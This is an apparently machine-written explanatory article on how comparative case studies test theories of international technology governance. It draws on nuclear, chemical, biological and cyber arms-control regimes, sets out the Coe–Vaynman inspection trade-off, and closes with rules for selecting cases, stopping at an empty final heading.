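# Comparative case studies as tests of theories of international technology governance

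## What it means to test a theory of technology governance with cases

International technology governance is states' joint control of technologies whose effects cross borders. Nearly every state has joined treaties that restrict nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while no treaty sets general limits on military cyber operations. Political scientists have offered rival explanations for this difference, based on the distribution of power among states, the properties of the technology, or shared moral norms. They test these explanations against past episodes, usually by examining a few in detail. A comparative case study compares two or more such episodes.

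The puzzle behind this work is why states cooperate when no higher authority can enforce their promises. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, reasoned that if conflict is the normal condition of world politics, lasting patterns of cooperation need explaining most.

### What a regime is

Scholars call such a lasting pattern a regime. In studies of technology, the word covers the rules, treaties and organisations by which states govern one matter, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. The standard definition, from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), is somewhat wider and covers the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which participants' expectations converge. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that more nuclear-armed states would make the world more dangerous. Norms are general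 rights and obligations, such as the duty of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Rules are specific commands and prohibitions, such as the obligation to admit inspectors. Decision-making procedures are the ways in which members reach and carry out common decisions, such as the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years.

A regime has to last even when its members' short-term interests change. Both sides in the Korean War observed certain limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Robert Jervis, a contributor to the volume Krasner edited, argued that these limits were not a regime, because each side kept to them out of short-term calculation and changed its behaviour when its power or interests changed.

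Breaches of a regime also differ in kind. Krasner used two examples to distinguish weakening a regime from attacking its foundations. Spies who work under diplomatic cover break the rules on the treatment of envoys, but they do so secretly, which leaves the norm intact. The groups that seized American diplomats with the approval of Iran's government challenged the norm itself. Anyone who records whether states obey a treaty needs to make the same distinction.

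Some scholars doubt that regimes have any effect. Susan Strange argued in the same volume that regimes give way as soon as bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so talking about them hides the real causes of behaviour. Krasner thought this was probably the most common view in the field. Most of his contributors took a middle position, that a regime can change what states do when each state pursuing its own interest alone would leave them all worse off. Why states create a regime and whether it then changes their conduct are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

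### The regimes that supply the cases

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations press release *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and states founded it in 1957. Its inspectors check that the parties without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants to bombs.

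Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. It matters most for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for warheads. The boundary of peaceful use is partly a matter of negotiation. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over nuclear proliferation centred on disagreements about where that boundary lies.

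The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and it has no inspectorate. Its more than 180 member states may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a permanent body in The Hague, carries out inspections.

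Internet governance has no single treaty or membership. ICANN, a private non-profit organisation, has coordinated the domain name system since 1998, and engineers agree on technical standards in voluntary bodies. The Budapest Convention of 2001 commits several dozen states to cooperate against cybercrime. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' operations against one another, including that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure.

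Anyone explaining these regimes must first decide which outcome the theory explains, such as whether states signed an agreement, how they verify it, or whether they obey it. The choice can change whether a case supports a theory. Nearly every state belongs to the NPT, yet in May 2026 its parties ended a review conference without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* records. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) considered that the treaty survives with diminished legitimacy. The NPT could therefore support a theory of why states join treaties but contradict a theory of how treaties keep their authority. Similarly, the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett write in *Phase One* that a researcher studying how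 wars end must first decide whether the outcome is a cease-fire or a settlement of the issues over which the parties fought.

### Why writers on AI turned to these cases

The nuclear case attracted new readers after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of experts signed a statement that ranked controlling AI with preventing nuclear war. According to Röhrlich, the comparison appeals to people because AI also has both beneficial and harmful applications, and because some observers think the present resembles the 1940s, when the rules for a powerful technology were still undecided. Critics reply that states held the risky nuclear technologies whereas companies drive AI, and that no event has demonstrated a catastrophic danger from AI as Hiroshima and Nagasaki did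 for the bomb. Röhrlich thinks that history can inform AI governance but can't supply a blueprint for it.

### Why researchers study a few cases closely

Researchers cannot give a new technology to one of two equivalent groups of states, withhold it from the other, and see which group signs a treaty. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) notes that experiments are seldom feasible in political science, with exceptions such as conflict simulations and psychological experiments. Researchers therefore rely on observation, either analyzing many cases statistically or studying a few in depth.

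The choice between case studies and statistics depends on the surviving record. Van Evera argues that case studies often allow more and stronger tests in research on the causes of war, because historians have documented a few wars in great depth and the record deteriorates sharply after the best-documented fifteen or twenty. He finds statistics relatively more effective for elections, since thousands are well documented. Agreements on dangerous technologies resemble wars in this respect, and there may be even fewer of them. Jervis had already noted that regimes are rare in security, where one state's gain comes closer to being another's loss than it does in most economic affairs.

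A single case can test a theory of technology governance because it can hold many observations. If fear of inspection shaped a treaty, for instance, the fear should appear in negotiating instructions, in the drafts that a delegation rejected and in the timing of its concessions. In 1966 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley pressed the objection that a few cases can prove nothing, since the possible causes outnumber them. With three treaties and six candidate causes, many combinations of causes would fit the facts equally well. Campbell withdrew the objection nine years later because, as Levy (2008) recounts in *Case Studies*, a theory about one case has implications for dozens of details within it, and each detail is a chance for the theory to fail. However, details from a single negotiation show little about whether the same cause operates elsewhere.

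Such a test depends on what counts as a case. Most specialists in the method now follow George and Bennett in treating a case as one instance of a class of events. Levy explains that, on this view, aspects of the Cuban missile crisis are cases of coercive diplomacy or crisis management, but the crisis itself is not a case. Likewise, the negotiation of the NPT is a case of treaty-making between rivals, and North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was leaving the treaty is a case of withdrawal. For theories of technology governance, a case is commonly one technology over one period in which states tried, or could have tried, to control it.

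### Illustrating, generating and testing

Case studies serve different purposes, and the same episode can be used for any of them. Levy distinguishes studies that aim only to explain a single episode from those that generate hypotheses and those that test them. Between generating and testing he places the plausibility probe, a small trial study that shows whether a full test would be worth doing. He counts brief illustrative cases as probes.

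An illustration makes an argument easier to grasp by showing one instance of it. Altman's reference to the IAEA is an illustration. It shows that states once built an international body to oversee a dangerous technology, which is enough to refute anyone who calls such a body impossible. It doesn't show how often such attempts fail or what they need to succeed. Older writing on international relations often treated illustrations as proof, which Van Evera calls arguing by example. He accepts examples as evidence only if they represent, at least crudely, the whole body of relevant data, or if the author gives enough detail to make up a proper case study. The label "plausibility probe" can hide the same weakness, and a colleague told Levy that it was everybody's favourite kind of case study "because it is a cop-out".

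To generate a theory, the researcher instead works from the case to the general claim. Episodes that existing theories fail to explain are especially useful. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, cite research on the 1991 Gulf War, when several countries paid far more towards the American-led coalition than the dominant theories of alliances implied. The researchers traced the large German and Japanese payments to American pressure on allies that depended on the United States for their security, and proposed this dependence as a factor that scholars of alliances had neglected.

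Testing a claim means checking it against evidence that could have contradicted it. Levy therefore rules out testing a theory on the cases, or the aspects of cases, used to build it. This rule is especially restrictive in a field with so few regimes, because someone who derives a theory from the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties together has already used most of the material available to test it.

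Van Evera rejects the rule against reusing evidence and lists it among the myths of method. He argues that investigators nearly always know something of their data before they test, so blind testing is unattainable, and that no one could police a ban. He would rely on professional honesty instead. His objection is sound as far as cheating goes, but honest researchers face the problem too. Facts cannot contradict a theory built around them, as George and Bennett put it, and they would fit just as well if the theory were false. Their solution is less strict than excluding the whole case, since a researcher may develop an explanation from part of the record and test it on another part, for example by predicting what an archive will contain before it opens.

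### What makes a test fair

Researchers should fix their predictions before looking at the evidence. Levy recommends writing down beforehand the leading explanations (including the researcher's own), what the historical record should show if each is right, and which findings would lead the researcher to accept or reject each one. This matters even more when the evidence comes from historians' books, because historians have theoretical leanings too, and a political scientist who shares them will find them confirmed.

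Testing a theory also requires a rival theory to compare it with. The founding of the IAEA, for example, seems to fit the claim that the shock of Hiroshima moved leaders to build nuclear institutions. But Röhrlich reports that the first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the end of the war, and that Eisenhower's proposal also served to legitimise nuclear technology and draw public attention to its peaceful uses. The agency's existence is compatible with either account. To decide between them, a researcher would need evidence that fits one but not the other, such as the reasons officials gave one another in private when they drafted the proposal.

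Van Evera judges the strength of a test by whether the theory's prediction is unique and whether it is certain. A prediction is unique if no other known theory makes it, and certain if it must come true whenever the theory is true. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a bellicose meeting with his military leaders, which some historians read as proof of a plot to start a major war. Others answer that the Kaiser often blew off steam, so such a meeting could have happened without a plot and the prediction was not unique. Van Evera's example for certainty is the claim that American leaders conspired to bring about the war of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Their diaries and letters contain no trace of a conspiracy, but defenders of the theory reply that good conspirators leave none. If a lack of archival evidence cannot count against the theory, searching the archives was a weak test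 of it.

A test can also be unfair to a theory if it uses cases the theory was not meant to cover. Theda Skocpol limited her theory of social revolutions to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies. Barbara Geddes challenged it with Latin American cases, several of which Skocpol had explicitly excluded. George and Bennett argue that those cases could not refute the theory, and that a better critique would have looked for failures within its scope or challenged how Skocpol defined that scope.

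The same authors call Scott Sagan's work on the safety of American nuclear weapons an excellent example of a test between rival theories. Sagan compared two theories of how organisations handle hazardous technology. High reliability theory holds that an organisation with the right priorities and discipline can run dangerous systems safely. Normal accidents theory is more pessimistic about serious failures in complex systems. Neither theory rules out a catastrophe, so the absence of an accidental nuclear war could not show which was right. Sagan therefore worked out where their predictions differed. For example, some measures that high reliability theorists recommend would, according to normal accidents theorists, make accidents more likely. He then examined situations, several from the Cuban missile crisis, in which the theories implied different levels of safety.

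The setting favoured the optimistic theory, because American leaders gave high priority to preventing an accidental war, they had money to spend on it, and the crews lived under strict military discipline. Sagan nevertheless found a series of smaller failures and near misses that he judged only the pessimistic theory could explain. George and Bennett consider this a convincing basis for conclusions about the safety of American nuclear weapons as a whole. Todd LaPorte, a leading adherent of the high reliability school, later debated Sagan's book in print with Charles Perrow, the founder of the pessimistic one.

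## Turning each theory into predictions that a case could contradict

Sagan could test two theories of nuclear safety because he had first identified where their predictions differed. Testing theories of technology governance requires the same step. Each theory is a causal chain from a condition, such as unequal power or poor intelligence, through governments' choices to an agreement or the lack of one. A researcher who writes out the chain can predict what the historical record should contain if each link is real. The main theories fall into five families: power; information and institutional design; norms; experts and domestic politics; and timing.

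### Power

States often agree that they would gain from common rules but disagree about which rules to have. In a 1991 article on global communications, Krasner described this as a choice among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can gain without another losing. In his theory, relative power settles the dispute. Each side already understands what it would gain or lose, so knowledge and institutions don't settle it.

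He compared four areas. No regime formed in radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was uneven and states shared no basic principles. Regimes did form in telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, where no state could resolve the dispute alone, and their principles and rules changed as national power changed. Daniel Drezner later built a typology of global regulation around the interests of the great powers.

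The power theory would be weakened if strong states accepted rules they had opposed throughout, or if rules stayed the same long after power had shifted. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offer an apparent example of the second outcome. Germany and Japan have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that excluded them from the United Nations Security Council. A defender of the theory can reasonably answer that institutions adjust slowly, but unless the researcher states in advance how long the delay may last, no case of unchanged rules could contradict the theory.

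### Information and institutional design

Koremenos and colleagues treat institutions as tools that states design to solve particular problems. They assume that cooperation is already possible and explain the form it takes. They focus on five features of an institution: who may join, which issues it covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls its decisions, and how easily its rules can change. They argue that these features depend on how many states are involved, how much they disagree over the division of gains, how tempted they are to cheat, and what they are uncertain about.

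A government can be uncertain about other states' behaviour, their preferences or the state of the world. If it has renounced biological weapons, it may be unable to tell whether others have done the same, which is uncertainty about behaviour. It may not know whether a rival is arming for safety or for conquest, which is uncertainty about preferences. It may also not know how much oil lies under disputed islands, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. The type of uncertainty affects the prediction because flexible rules may help states cope with an uncertain world but do nothing to reveal cheating.

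One of Koremenos and colleagues' conjectures is that states restrict membership more as the temptation to cheat grows. The NPT seems to contradict this, since cheating on it could be very rewarding and nearly every state belongs. But they also allow that not every conjecture applies to every case, and leave individual studies to determine which do. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the conjecture covers the NPT before looking at its membership, because otherwise any case that contradicts the conjecture can be excused afterwards.

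### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is about whether states reach an agreement at all. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of cheating insufficient to explain failure, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn other things, such as where to aim a missile. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that it endangers the other.

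This can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that cheating is detected at a given level of inspection. An agreement with inspections is feasible only if some value of *p* satisfies

*floor* ≤ *p* ≤ *ceiling*

The floor is the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating. The ceiling is the highest probability that inspections can reach before they reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

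The following example uses invented numbers and does not discount future gains. Two states have 100 units of value to divide. Without an agreement, an arms race would leave the inspecting state with 60 and the state that might arm with 30, so an agreement would save 10. Each secret attempt to arm uses up 2 units and succeeds one time in five. Success would leave the arming state with 70 instead of 30.

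An attempt therefore brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. But the arming state loses the agreement's reward of 10 units if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if it fails and the other side detects it. The expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 10, where *p* is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. This loss equals the expected gain when *p* is 0.5, so the agreement can deter an attempt only if that chance is at least 50 per cent.

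For the ceiling, suppose that the arming state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, and that this option is worth 36 to it. An agreement must offer it at least that much, which leaves at most 64 for the inspecting state. The inspecting state can get 60 from conflict without any help from inspectors, and what they learn adds to that figure. If the relevant plants are civilian and stand apart from military sites, each ten percentage points of detection might add half a unit. The ceiling is then 80 per cent, and any level of inspection between 50 and 80 per cent will do. If the plants are inside military bases, each ten points might add a whole unit. The ceiling falls to 40 per cent and no level of inspection works, although an agreement would save both states money. (The example holds the floor constant. In the full model, inspections that weaken the arming state can also raise the floor.)

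Inspections are unnecessary if a state's own spies and satellites already provide enough detection. The theory thus has three predictions:

- If unilateral monitoring reaches the floor, states make an agreement without inspections.
- If it does not, but the floor is no higher than the ceiling, they make an agreement with inspections.
- If unilateral monitoring falls short and the floor is above the ceiling, they make none.

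According to the online appendix, in which Coe and Vaynman give their proofs, the main results also hold when both states can arm.

Researchers cannot observe the floor or the ceiling directly, and if they infer a low ceiling from failed negotiations, no case can contradict the theory. The weapon's physical properties and the character of the inspected state provide evidence that is independent of how the negotiations ended. Weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods require more intrusive inspection. Inspection is riskier where the sites hold other secrets or the government conceals much about the country. For example, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs involves a few large, slow plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons could require inspectors at many military bases. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) develops the point about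 dual-use technology into a separate theory based on distinguishability and integration.

### What the evidence for the trade-off can bear

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, so unilateral monitoring was inadequate. The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these.

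That pattern is strong evidence because the most familiar rival explanation does not predict it. If Iraq had obstructed inspectors to hide weapons, there should have been weapons to find, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Recordings of Saddam's meetings also show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. The argument is weaker where it claims that enough inspection would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. Coe and Vaynman rely partly on the Iraq Survey Group's thorough search after the invasion. The search shows that inspectors could have established the facts, but not that the American government would have accepted their findings in 2002.

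The second case compares different weapons in the same period. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London between the world wars limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought investigation "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. States also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription could expand an army quickly. Inspection would have helped, as the Allies had found when supervising German disarmament, but Britain feared it would expose how far its own stocks had dwindled.

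But the British documents only partly match the theory. In the model, a state fears that its adversary will exploit what inspectors learn. British ministers also feared that France would see Britain's weakness and stop trusting its promise to defend France. Both are dangers of transparency, but the model covers only the first. A strict test of the model would have to separate the two fears in the documents.

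The Cold War cases come in pairs, each with one failed negotiation and one success. Talks in 1964 on freezing the superpowers' strategic arsenals failed, but similar talks later produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Their other pair is two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production plant and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders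 also decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, which complicates this last comparison. A new leader could have changed the Soviet assessment of inspections, or wanted an agreement for other reasons and accepted inspections to get it. The order in which Soviet officials changed their minds would help decide between these accounts.

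### Norms

Theories in the norms family hold that states can come to see a weapon as illegitimate and avoid it even when it would be useful. Richard Price's history of the chemical weapons taboo traces the stigma to the Hague conference of 1899, where states renounced gas shells before armies had used them in a major war. Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions about nuclear weapons from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991. She argued that fear of retaliation could not explain restraint towards opponents without nuclear weapons, and that officials increasingly saw nuclear use as unacceptable.

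In this chain, campaigners or governments stigmatize the weapon, and leaders show restraint because they come to share that view or fear condemnation by others. Private records should therefore contain moral or reputational objections, and states that break the norm should hide the breach or make excuses for it. The theory would lose support if leaders discussed using the weapon freely and rejected it only on military grounds, or if they used it openly and suffered no consequences.

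The order of events can also distinguish this theory from the design theory. Koremenos and colleagues accept that institutions sometimes spread norms but insist that states create the institutions deliberately. The stigma could have caused the treaty only if it existed before states signed.

### Experts and domestic politics

Two explanations concern what happens inside states. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American strategists had worked out the theory of nuclear arms control before officials adopted it. In his account, the ideas then spread to Soviet counterparts and helped produce the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If he is right, the experts' proposals should predate the government's position, officials should have had contact with the experts, and the treaty should resemble what the experts proposed. Evidence that officials had settled on the same policy before meeting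 the experts would count against his explanation.

The other explanation concerns political upheaval. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic changes, such as new leaders or social unrest, can enable adversaries to reach arms control agreements. In earlier work, she and Coe treated domestic politics as secondary. They argued that hawks can block agreements because the trade-off so often prevents governments from accepting inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. The two positions are compatible if upheaval changes how leaders judge the trade-off. To show that upheaval has an effect of its own, a researcher would need a case in which it led to an agreement while the weapon, the monitoring technology and the risks of inspection stayed the same.

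### Timing

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that the chance of effective rules depends on a technology's age. While a technology is new, states don't know what it will do, and the capacity to develop it is unevenly distributed. This creates a severe collective action problem, in which states fail to secure a common gain because each acts on its own interest, and it prevents robust agreement. The problem eases with time, but by then firms, infrastructure and habits have grown up around the technology and its existing rules, a condition called sociotechnical lock-in. The rules may then become firmer, but their content changes little.

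If a theory attributes failed regulation to uncertainty when a technology is new and to lock-in when it is mature, a researcher can explain any failure by choosing the label afterwards. To prevent this, the definitions of "new" and "mature" must not depend on the result.

### The predictions side by side

The table condenses each family of theories into predictions about three outcomes. Some entries go beyond the original works. For example, Price and Tannenwald explain restraint rather than inspection, so the verification entry for norms is an extrapolation.

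| Theory | Does an agreement arise? | How is it verified? | When does it come? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes, if the strongest states want rules and cannot get their way alone | In ways that burden weaker states more | When strong states' interests align; terms change after power shifts | Strong states accept a rule they opposed throughout |
| Information and design | Yes, if monitoring can deter cheating without revealing too much | By national intelligence if that is enough, otherwise by limited inspections | When monitoring improves or becomes less revealing | States refuse inspections that both sides privately consider sufficient and safe |
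| Norms | Yes, if a stigma is already widespread | Lightly, since condemnation also deters | After the stigma has spread | Private records contain only military reasons for restraint |
| Experts and domestic politics | Yes, if experts persuade officials or upheaval opens the way | Along lines that experts had proposed | After experts gain access, or during political change | Officials adopt the policy before contact with experts and under stable leadership |
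| Timing | Weak or none at first; firmer rules later | Loosely at first, then by firmer procedures | Early rules are vague; later ones keep their content | States agree on strict rules while uncertainty is high, or overturn entrenched ones |

### How a vague outcome lets every theory pass

Suppose a researcher asks whether naval arms control between the wars succeeded. Coe and Vaynman observe that the treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade but prevented neither an arms race nor a world war. If the researcher records a success, all five families of theory can explain it. The tonnage ratios reflected the relative power of Britain, the United States and Japan, and spies could count battleships. The last war had horrified the public, governments wanted to save money, and the battleship was a familiar technology. All five can also explain a failure, by pointing to Japan's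 growing power, aircraft that nobody could monitor, weak norms against rearmament, political change in Germany and Japan, and shipyards that depended on naval orders.

A narrower question removes this freedom. If the outcome to be explained is which weapons states limited and whether they provided for inspections, a treaty limiting aircraft without inspections would have contradicted Coe and Vaynman's theory. The power theory allows such a treaty but rules out ratios that favoured the weaker navies against the wishes of the stronger. Coe and Vaynman's theory then explains which arms were limited and the power theory explains how much each state was allowed, so the two are not rivals.

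Koremenos and colleagues warn against replacing "success" with a single scale from weak to strong institutions, because such a scale merges features that vary separately. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has central panels that judge disputes but leaves retaliation to the injured member, so it would score high or low depending on which feature the researcher had in mind.

A usable definition of reaching an agreement specifies the states, the deadline and the threshold. For example, an agreement might count as reached if the three states with the largest arsenals brought a written treaty with numerical limits into force within ten years of the first formal proposal. The numbers are open to argument, but two people who disagree about the theory could apply this definition and record the same result.

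### From illustration to test: nuclear power and synthetic biology

*A theory of international technology regulation* uses nuclear power to illustrate how rules harden late in a technology's development. Its example of uncertainty hampering rules early on is synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions. Both cases fit the theory, but the paper used the theory to choose what to look at. The two technologies are also so different that their rules may differ for reasons unrelated to age.

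The history of nuclear safety is detailed enough for a proper test. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, under which states report on their own plants and review one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that set stricter design goals for new plants and would also have applied to existing ones. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. This outcome is consistent with lock-in, but also with powerful states disliking outside control.

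The two explanations predict different objections from diplomats. If lock-in was the cause, diplomats should have objected mainly to the cost of upgrading existing plants, and states with old reactors should have resisted more than states planning their first. If powerful states were defending their independence, they should have objected as firmly to binding rules for new plants as to rules for existing ones. The negotiating records should show which objections the delegations raised. The timing theory faces a further problem, because the rules hardened soon after disasters. To attribute this change to a gradual decline in uncertainty, the researcher would have to show that governments were already moving towards firmer rules before 1986.

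Synthetic biology is harder to use as a test because its later stage has not happened. Uncertainty, the commercial interests of leading countries, or the absence of a major accident could each explain why its rules are weak today. Researchers can compare applications within the field. If uncertainty is the obstacle, states should have agreed on firmer rules for the applications whose effects scientists understand best. Researchers can also make a forecast, which cannot have been fitted to the facts because the outcome is not yet known. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up a process for monitoring and assessing new developments in synthetic biology. The theory implies that this approach will become more formal over the coming decades but will not be replaced by a substantially different one.

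A full test would also look for cases that seem to contradict the theory. In 1987, states agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase the chemicals out. Industry had used them for decades, so this was a late and drastic change to an entrenched technology. The theory's defenders could reply that there were few earlier international rules to be locked in, or that substitutes were unusually easy to find. Either reply would narrow the theory to certain technologies, and the researcher would then have to apply the same limit to nuclear power and synthetic biology.

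## Choosing the cases

Defenders of the timing theory could explain away the ozone treaty by deciding, after seeing its outcome, that the theory doesn't cover it. Researchers prevent this by deciding which cases a theory covers before they look at how each one ended.

### The case universe

The case universe is the full set of cases to which a theory applies. A researcher defines it with written rules about what counts as one case, which technologies and states qualify, and what period it covers.

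The rules for selecting and counting cases can change the result. Suppose a theory explains why states agree to limit weapons, and the researcher studies attempts to limit weapons between 1899 and 2020, but only those made when at least two major powers possessed the weapon. This rule excludes the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, because only the United States then had the bomb. The plan would be included if the rule also covered weapons that a second power was still developing. The researcher might also count each technology once per decade to get more cases. But a nuclear treaty signed in one decade affects what states do in the next, so the extra cases are not independent.

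The universe of cases must also suit the outcome being studied. Schwab, in a project for the Alva Myrdal Center for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, examined whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design. She selected agreements from 1963 onwards on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that at least one of the United States, Russia and China had signed, and left out unilateral commitments. These rules suit her question, because only existing agreements have a design to compare. Her cases couldn't be used to test why states reach agreements, since they include none where states failed to reach one.

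### Which failures count

To explain whether states reach agreements, a researcher also needs negative cases, in which an agreement was possible but none came about. In any year most states sign nothing about most technologies, and hardly any of these non-events are informative. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, give the example of Skocpol's theory of social revolutions. She did not study the United States in 1900, Canada in 1890 or Australia in 1950, none of which had a social revolution, and few people would say that she should have. Under their possibility principle, researchers should include a negative case only if the outcome could have occurred in it.

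Including irrelevant cases can make unrelated factors look related. Suppose 20 pairs of states possess a certain weapon. Ten pairs are rivals and ten are not, and three pairs in each group have agreed to limit the weapon, so rivalry makes no difference. Adding 990 non-rival pairs that do not have the weapon, and so have no agreement about it, lowers the share of non-rivals with an agreement from 30 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Rivalry then seems to make agreement a hundred times as likely.

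Mahoney and Goertz use the causes in the theory to judge whether an outcome was possible. The researcher sets a threshold for each cause and keeps the negative cases in which at least one cause reaches it. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study of government intervention driven by economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, tried this with thresholds set first at the median of each variable and then at the average. Either way, it could exclude only a negligible number of cases, probably because the universe of cases was already narrow. It then identified the cases in which intervention had been most likely and drew four of them at random.

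The appendix's objection that such thresholds are subjective is fair. Its claim that irrelevant cases only make a real relationship look weaker is wrong when those cases lack the supposed cause, as the example of the rival states shows.

A researcher who uses a theory's own causes to judge whether a technology agreement was possible can end up protecting the theory from the test. Coe and Vaynman, for example, predict no agreement where the inspections needed to deter cheating would reveal too much. If the researcher excludes all such cases as impossible, the test loses the cases where the theory predicts no agreement. It is safer to judge possibility by evidence that does not depend on the theory, such as formal talks, a draft treaty, a government's internal study of possible limits, or an agreement on a similar technology.

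By these criteria, the failed talks of 1964 on freezing strategic arsenals are a negative case. START II, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 1993, never entered into force. It is a negative case if the outcome being studied is a treaty in force, but a positive one if the outcome is a signed treaty. The lack of a ban on nuclear weapons in 1900 is an irrelevant case, because nobody knew then that such weapons could exist.

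General limits on military cyber operations are harder to classify. No formal treaty conference on them has collapsed, but governments have agreed on voluntary norms, so a stricter agreement was at least conceivable. Two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to include them, so the choice belongs in the written rules. Leaving out everything that states never formally negotiated would omit the cases where agreement was least likely, because governments often don't propose what they expect others to refuse.

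### Why successes alone mislead

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way, as when a study includes only treaties that worked. The following table shows 20 invented arms control regimes. A regime counts as having held if no member seriously broke its rules in its first 20 years.

| | Held | Broke down | Total | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 4 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
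| Without inspections | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| Share with inspections | 80% | 80% | 80% | |

Four of the five successful regimes had inspections, but inspections were equally common among the failures, so regimes with inspections held no more often than regimes without them. Someone who studied only the successes might well call inspections decisive.

The five successes, four of which had inspections, are compatible on their own with almost any conclusion about whether inspections help. If only three of the 15 failures had had inspections, four of the seven inspected regimes would have held, compared with one of the 13 without inspections. If 14 of the failures had had them, inspected regimes would have done worse, with four of 18 holding, compared with one of the two without inspections.

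Inspections may work even though inspected regimes in the full table hold only as often as the others. States may insist on inspections mainly where cheating is most tempting, and the inspections may then make up for the greater temptation. This is why Koremenos (2009) argues in *The Continent of International Law* that researchers cannot compare agreements without first understanding the problems that states were trying to solve.

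She also gives a real example of selection on the outcome. Early quantitative studies of international cooperation counted intergovernmental organisations, and one found 208 of them. The United Nations treaty collection holds more than 50,000 agreements, most of which create no organisation. A study confined to organisations can't explain why states choose to create them in some cases and not in others.

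### When successes are enough

A claim about a necessary condition is an exception. For example, only a regime that held without inspections could contradict the claim that no regime can hold without them, so a researcher can look for one among the successes alone. The table contains one such regime, which is enough to refute the claim. The 15 failures have no bearing on the claim, because a necessary condition need not guarantee success.

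Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that comparing very different cases with the same outcome can rule out a supposed necessary cause, but gives only weak evidence that any particular factor caused the outcome. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention disproves the claim that states will never ban a whole class of weapons without inspections, but it is little help in explaining why they banned biological weapons.

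A claim that passes the test may still be trivial. Every successful treaty had negotiators, but so did nearly every failed one. A condition can also be present in every success by chance. If four-fifths of all regimes have inspections, five regimes that held for unrelated reasons would all have them about one time in three. To find out whether a necessary condition matters, the researcher has to check how often it was also present in the failures.

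### Choosing deliberately or at random

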